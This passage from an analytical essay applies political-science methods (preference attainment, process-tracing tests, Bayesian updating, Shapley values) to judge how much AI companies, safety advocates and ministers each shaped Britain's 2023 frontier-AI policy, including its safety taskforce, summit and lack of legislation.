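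In a variant called paired comparison, the researcher compares each pair of groups on each decision and gives a point to the one whose position was closer to the outcome, or half a point to each if they tie. The researcher then removes points that a group got through luck or a stronger ally, and adds up the rest. With *n* groups there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so companies, safety advocates and rights groups would make three pairs, but ten organisations would make 45.

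This scoring is unfair to groups that ask for a lot. Imagine a scale from 0, where the government ignores frontier AI, to 10, where it bans further development. Suppose ministers would have chosen 1 without outside pressure, the companies want 3, Pause AI wants 10, and the government ends up at 3. The companies get a perfect score and Pause AI does badly, even if its campaign was the only reason ministers moved from 1 to 3. Dür suspects that a similar problem explains an odd result about the 1992 climate convention, in which paired comparison rated the United States as much less influential than the EU and Japan.

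It also matters what would have happened if ministers had decided nothing, which researchers call the reversion point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that estimates of a group's success change when they take this into account. Britain had no law on frontier models in March 2023, so a company that did not want one only needed ministers to do nothing. The absence of a law at the end of the year is therefore a much less impressive success than getting one passed would have been.

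The method also requires knowing what each group wanted, but public positions may be strategic. OpenAI told the Lords that it supported regulation but did not ask for a testing law. It may have opposed such a law, had no view, or been waiting to see a draft.

### Tracing how decisions came about

Process tracing means breaking an explanation into steps and looking for evidence of each. If company warnings turned the Taskforce towards safety, for example, someone from a company must have warned Sunak. The warning must have persuaded him, or made him take existing fears more seriously. He or his advisers must then have told officials to change the Taskforce's purpose.

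Beach and Pedersen argue in *Process-Tracing Methods* that a conclusion about such a chain is only as strong as the weakest test of any link, and they note that the middle links are often the hardest to test. The British case has this problem because no public document covers what Sunak was thinking, or what happened in his office, between his April meeting with DeepMind and his June speech. An explanation that begins with Hinton's meetings with ministers, or with Nitarshan Rajkumar's arrival in DSIT, has the same gap.

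Beach and Pedersen distinguish four kinds of evidence. Pattern evidence includes counts of meetings, and sequence evidence concerns the order of events. Trace evidence proves by its existence that something happened, as authentic minutes prove that a meeting took place. Account evidence is the content of a source, such as what the minutes record people saying. The public record on Britain has a reasonable amount of the first three kinds but very little account evidence, which is the most likely to show why Sunak changed the policy.

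Researchers also grade evidence by whether it would have to exist if the explanation were true, and whether it would be surprising if the explanation were false. Combining the two answers gives four tests. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* explains what passing or failing each one means, and the table adds a British example.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | British example |
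|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Supports the explanation slightly | Weakens it slightly | Company executives praise the summit in a government press release |
| Hoop | Keeps the explanation possible | Rules it out | A company warned Sunak before he changed the Taskforce's purpose |
| Smoking gun | Confirms the explanation | Weakens it somewhat | An adviser writes that No 10 will drop a testing law because a company objected |
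| Doubly decisive | Confirms it and rules out rivals | Rules it out | A complete, reliable record of the discussion in which Sunak chose the new purpose |

Hoop tests have been the most useful for 2023 because many of the dates are public. The turn to safety came before Hogarth's appointment, which counts against the claim that the appointment caused it, unless he was already advising No 10.

The July paper on frontier regulation came too late to influence the June announcements, but it could explain the September decision to rename the Taskforce. Passing this hoop test is only weak evidence that it did, because officials could have taken the word "frontier" from many people. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, formed an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum that year.

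The 30 May statement on extinction is a harder case, because Sunak may have seen an early copy before he invited the chiefs to a summit. Mahoney notes that considerable doubt about the evidence turns a hoop test, which can rule out a hypothesis, into a straw-in-the-wind test, which provides only weak evidence. The publication date therefore counts slightly against the statement as a cause of the summit but cannot rule it out.

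Nobody has published conclusive evidence of either group's influence. This is only weak evidence that they had none, particularly when so many records are closed. Dür warns that process tracing can underestimate the influence of lobbying because researchers can mistake a lack of sources for a lack of influence. In Britain, this mistake would probably lead researchers to underestimate the advocates more than the companies, because official lists record less of the advocates' contact with the government.

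Even a complete set of documents would not show what Britain would have done without one of the groups. Beach and Pedersen say that process tracing cannot establish that a cause was necessary for a type of outcome. They say researchers have to compare several cases to do that, and Britain in 2023 is only one case.

### What the decisions show

Dür thinks preference attainment tends to overestimate influence and process tracing tends to underestimate it, so he recommends combining them. The table compares seven features of the 2023 policy with what each side wanted, then gives a verdict based on evidence with known dates. It includes the government's own aims as a third possible cause.

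| Decision | Companies | Safety advocates | Government's own aims | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay attention to extreme risk | In favour | In favour | Had noticed the risk but gave it little weight | Both groups contributed; their shares are unknown | Medium |
| Turn the Taskforce towards safety | Willing to cooperate; may have liked the economic version too | In favour | Wanted Britain to lead on AI safety | Sunak's choice after warnings from both groups | Low |
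| Seek access to models before release | In favour, on their own terms | In favour; some wanted it to be compulsory | Wanted access | The government asked and the companies limited the terms | Medium |
| Do without model weights | Refused to hand them over | No agreed position on record | Asked for them, then gave up | The companies prevailed | High |
| Focus the summit on frontier AI | In favour | In favour | Wanted a global role for Britain | Both groups supported a choice that suited No 10 | Low |
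| Create a public body with technical staff | Supportive | Supportive; several joined or advised it | Wanted its own expertise | A government project whose work the advocates shaped more than the companies did | Medium |
| Pass no law in 2023 | No known demand for a British testing law | Many wanted binding rules | Preferred to wait | Mainly the government's existing preference | Medium |

High confidence means only a very surprising document would overturn the verdict. Medium confidence means the verdict is clearly more likely than the alternatives, and low confidence means it is a best guess that ordinary new evidence could reverse.

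A decision that both groups wanted cannot show which had more influence, because the same decision would be likely whichever group was stronger. Looking at more such decisions would not help.

The government also had its own preferences, so isolating the companies' influence requires a decision on which they disagreed with both the government and the advocates. The dispute over model weights comes closest. Officials asked for the weights and the companies refused, so ministers' own preferences cannot explain the result. But some advocates may have agreed with the refusal, which makes the dispute weaker evidence of the companies' influence relative to theirs. The high confidence applies only to the finding that the companies prevailed, not to how much the government lost.

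The lack of a law is better evidence for telling the two groups' influence apart, because many advocates wanted binding rules and did not get them. But ministers did not want a law, and the companies agreed with them or at least were not publicly asking for one. The advocates' failure to get binding rules therefore does not show that the companies prevented them.

Ministers' reluctance to pass new AI laws was already five or six years old when the chief executives visited Sunak, so the companies are unlikely to have been its original cause. Ritchie and colleagues trace the preference for an "agile" approach back to Theresa May's government in 2017, and a Lords committee concluded in 2018 that existing regulation was enough. The question remained partly open, since Boris Johnson's government promised in 2021 to consider new rules covering every sector.

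The EU offers a rough comparison. The same American companies could lobby in Brussels, which also had campaigners for stricter rules, and the EU still passed a law in 2024 with extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. This suggests that company opposition was not enough to stop a law, and that a government's existing aims matter a great deal. But a company can leave the British market more easily than the European one. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets, so the same companies may have had more influence over ministers in London.

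Access to models before release is easier to judge as two decisions, an approach Dür suggests for complicated policies. Everyone agreed that the government should see some models early, so that decision can't help distinguish the companies' influence from the advocates'. They disagreed about whether the government should have a right to see them. If TIME's account is right, the government deserves most of the credit for requesting access, and the companies bear most of the responsibility for the loose terms. Confidence in this conclusion is only medium because nobody has published the drafts.

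The government's own ambitions matter most for the summit, since No 10 did not need the companies or the advocates to prompt it to think about British prestige and diplomacy. In 2018 the Lords committee had suggested a global AI summit in London, although it wanted one about ethics, held by the end of 2019. Sunak's team also insisted on inviting China despite opposition from some Conservatives, because an agreement without China would have meant much less.

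But these older ambitions cannot explain everything. Johnson warned the United Nations about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, and the 2021 AI strategy ended by proposing more work on catastrophic dangers. Neither led to a safety taskforce. Something in the months before June 2023 made ministers act on a risk they had known about for years. ChatGPT and the warnings from Hinton and the chief executives are obvious candidates, but they all came within seven months of each other, so their order cannot show which mattered most.

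The testing body is the only feature for which there is some reason to rank the advocates' influence above the companies'. Its basic design came from inside the state: ministers modelled the Taskforce on the team that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Safety researchers and nonprofits then helped to choose and run its early work. A study of ministers' decisions alone would miss this influence on how the policy was carried out. But the two groups could plausibly be ranked differently, because the institute also hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and could not have tested unreleased models without the companies' agreement.

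### Updating a belief about the missing law

The tests used in process tracing draw informally on Bayesian reasoning (*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, 2014). Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a probability after seeing new evidence. The numbers used here to illustrate it are invented.

Two possible explanations for Britain's lack of an AI law in 2023 are that the companies kept the rules voluntary and that the government already wanted them to be voluntary. Someone with no reason to prefer either explanation starts by giving each a probability of 0.5.

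The evidence is the white paper of March 2023, in which ministers declined to introduce a law. If the government already wanted voluntary rules, this is almost what one would expect, so give it a probability of 0.95. If ministers had no settled view and only the companies' later pressure kept a law away, the white paper could have gone either way, so give it 0.5. The new probability of the company explanation is:

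(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.25 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 0.34

The probability of the company explanation falls from 50% to about 34%, and that of the government explanation rises to about 66%. The change is modest because the white paper was fairly likely under both explanations.

The conclusion someone draws from the white paper depends on their starting point. Someone who began by giving the company explanation a 70% probability would end at about 55% and still think it more likely than not, while someone who began at 30% would end at about 18%.

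The estimate also depends on when the companies began to influence ministers. If they had already helped to shape the white paper, its probability under the company explanation would be higher than 50%. Raising it to 80% would put the probability of the company explanation at about 46%, almost the same as at the start.

Another mistake would be to count the same evidence twice. In July 2022, Johnson's government had also proposed to avoid new legislation, but the white paper largely continued that plan, so the earlier proposal adds little evidence. Treating it as separate evidence with the same probabilities would lower the probability of the company explanation too far, to about 22%.

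The same arithmetic shows that finding a smoking gun would change the probability of an explanation much more than failing to find one. Suppose that, if the company explanation were true, a search of No 10's files would have a 20% chance of finding an email in which an adviser agreed to a company's request to keep testing voluntary, and that the chance would be 1% if the explanation were false. Finding the email would raise the explanation's probability from 34% to about 91%. Not finding it would lower the probability only to about 30%.

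The two explanations are compatible. The government may have wanted voluntary rules in 2023, then dropped the idea of a testing law in 2025 because of the companies. Beach and Pedersen caution against assuming that only one explanation can be right, because several causes can operate at once. The white paper is also better evidence about the absence of a law than about the terms of the June pledge, which came later.

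### Dividing credit when both groups mattered

The companies and the advocates may have made each other more effective in influencing some decisions. A nonprofit wrote the extinction statement, and the chief executives' signatures made it harder for a minister to dismiss. Researchers knew how to test models but needed the companies to give them access. In such cases, estimating each group's influence by asking what would have happened without it can credit both groups with the same effect.

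Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of Britain creating an AI safety institute in 2023 was 0.1 with neither group, 0.4 with only the companies, 0.3 with only the advocates and 0.8 with both. Together, the groups raised the chance by 0.7.

Removing the companies would lower the chance from 0.8 to 0.3, so their credit under this test is 0.5. Removing the advocates would lower it to 0.4, so their credit is 0.4. These add up to 0.9, more than the 0.7 that the groups achieved together, because both credits include the benefit of their combination.

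Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoid this. A group's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the groups join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Added by the companies | Added by the advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, then advocates | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Advocates, then companies | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
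| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The companies now get 0.4 and the advocates 0.3, which add up to the full 0.7. The orders serve only to share the credit fairly and do not describe who spoke to Sunak first.

Removing one group at a time can also give too little credit. If the chance would have been 0.1 with neither group and 0.8 with one or both, removing one group would make no difference, so each would get zero credit. Shapley values would give each group 0.35. The groups' influence on attention to extreme risk could easily have overlapped in this way, since Sunak might have heard much the same warning from Hinton if the chief executives had stayed silent.

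The calculation so far has included the government's contribution in the starting chance of 0.1. But Britain cannot set up a state institute without a government that wants one, so the government could reasonably count as a third participant. If the chance is zero without the government and the other numbers stay the same, the Shapley values are about 0.42 for the government, 0.22 for the companies and 0.17 for the advocates. Counting the government as a participant therefore moves it from no share of the credit to the largest share, even though the facts are the same.

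The companies rank above the advocates only because of the assumption that the companies alone would have achieved more (0.4 against 0.3). Swapping those two numbers would reverse the ranking. Shapley values divide the credit consistently, but someone has to supply the probabilities first. Comparisons with other countries would give very rough estimates, because their governments had different aims.

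### Records that would change the verdicts

Better evidence would help more than better arithmetic. These records would be the most useful:

- **No 10 papers from April to June 2023.** These would include the briefings for Sunak's meetings with the companies, notes of what people said, and the advice to change the Taskforce's purpose. If officials had recommended a safety programme before 24 April, the companies' meetings would matter less. If the advice relied on what DeepMind had told Sunak, they would matter more.
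- **Drafts of the June pledge.** These could show who added the words "or priority" to the promise of early access. If officials first asked for access before release and a company weakened the wording, the verdict that the companies limited the terms would become much firmer. If officials wrote the vague version themselves, it would need to change.
- **Advisers' diaries and messages.** These could show when No 10 first spoke to Hogarth, whether anyone there saw the extinction statement before 24 May, and how often advisers met researchers. The advocates' share of the credit for the turn to safety could rise considerably.
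- **Notes of Kyle's meetings with companies in early 2025.** They would not affect the verdicts on 2023, but they could show whether a company asked him to drop Labour's testing bill.
- **Dated interviews.** Sunak, his advisers, Clifford, Hogarth, Rajkumar and the company staff who attended the May meeting should each answer questions about particular decisions. An interviewer should ask when they first heard an idea and from whom, then check the answers against emails and calendars.

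New evidence probably wouldn't change the conclusion about model weights, because both sides seem to agree on what happened, but a single reliably dated memo might overturn the conclusion about the Taskforce's turn to safety. British government papers normally go to the National Archives after about 20 years, so some of the No 10 files may stay closed until the 2040s. Researchers could interview the people involved now, before they forget more of the dates.
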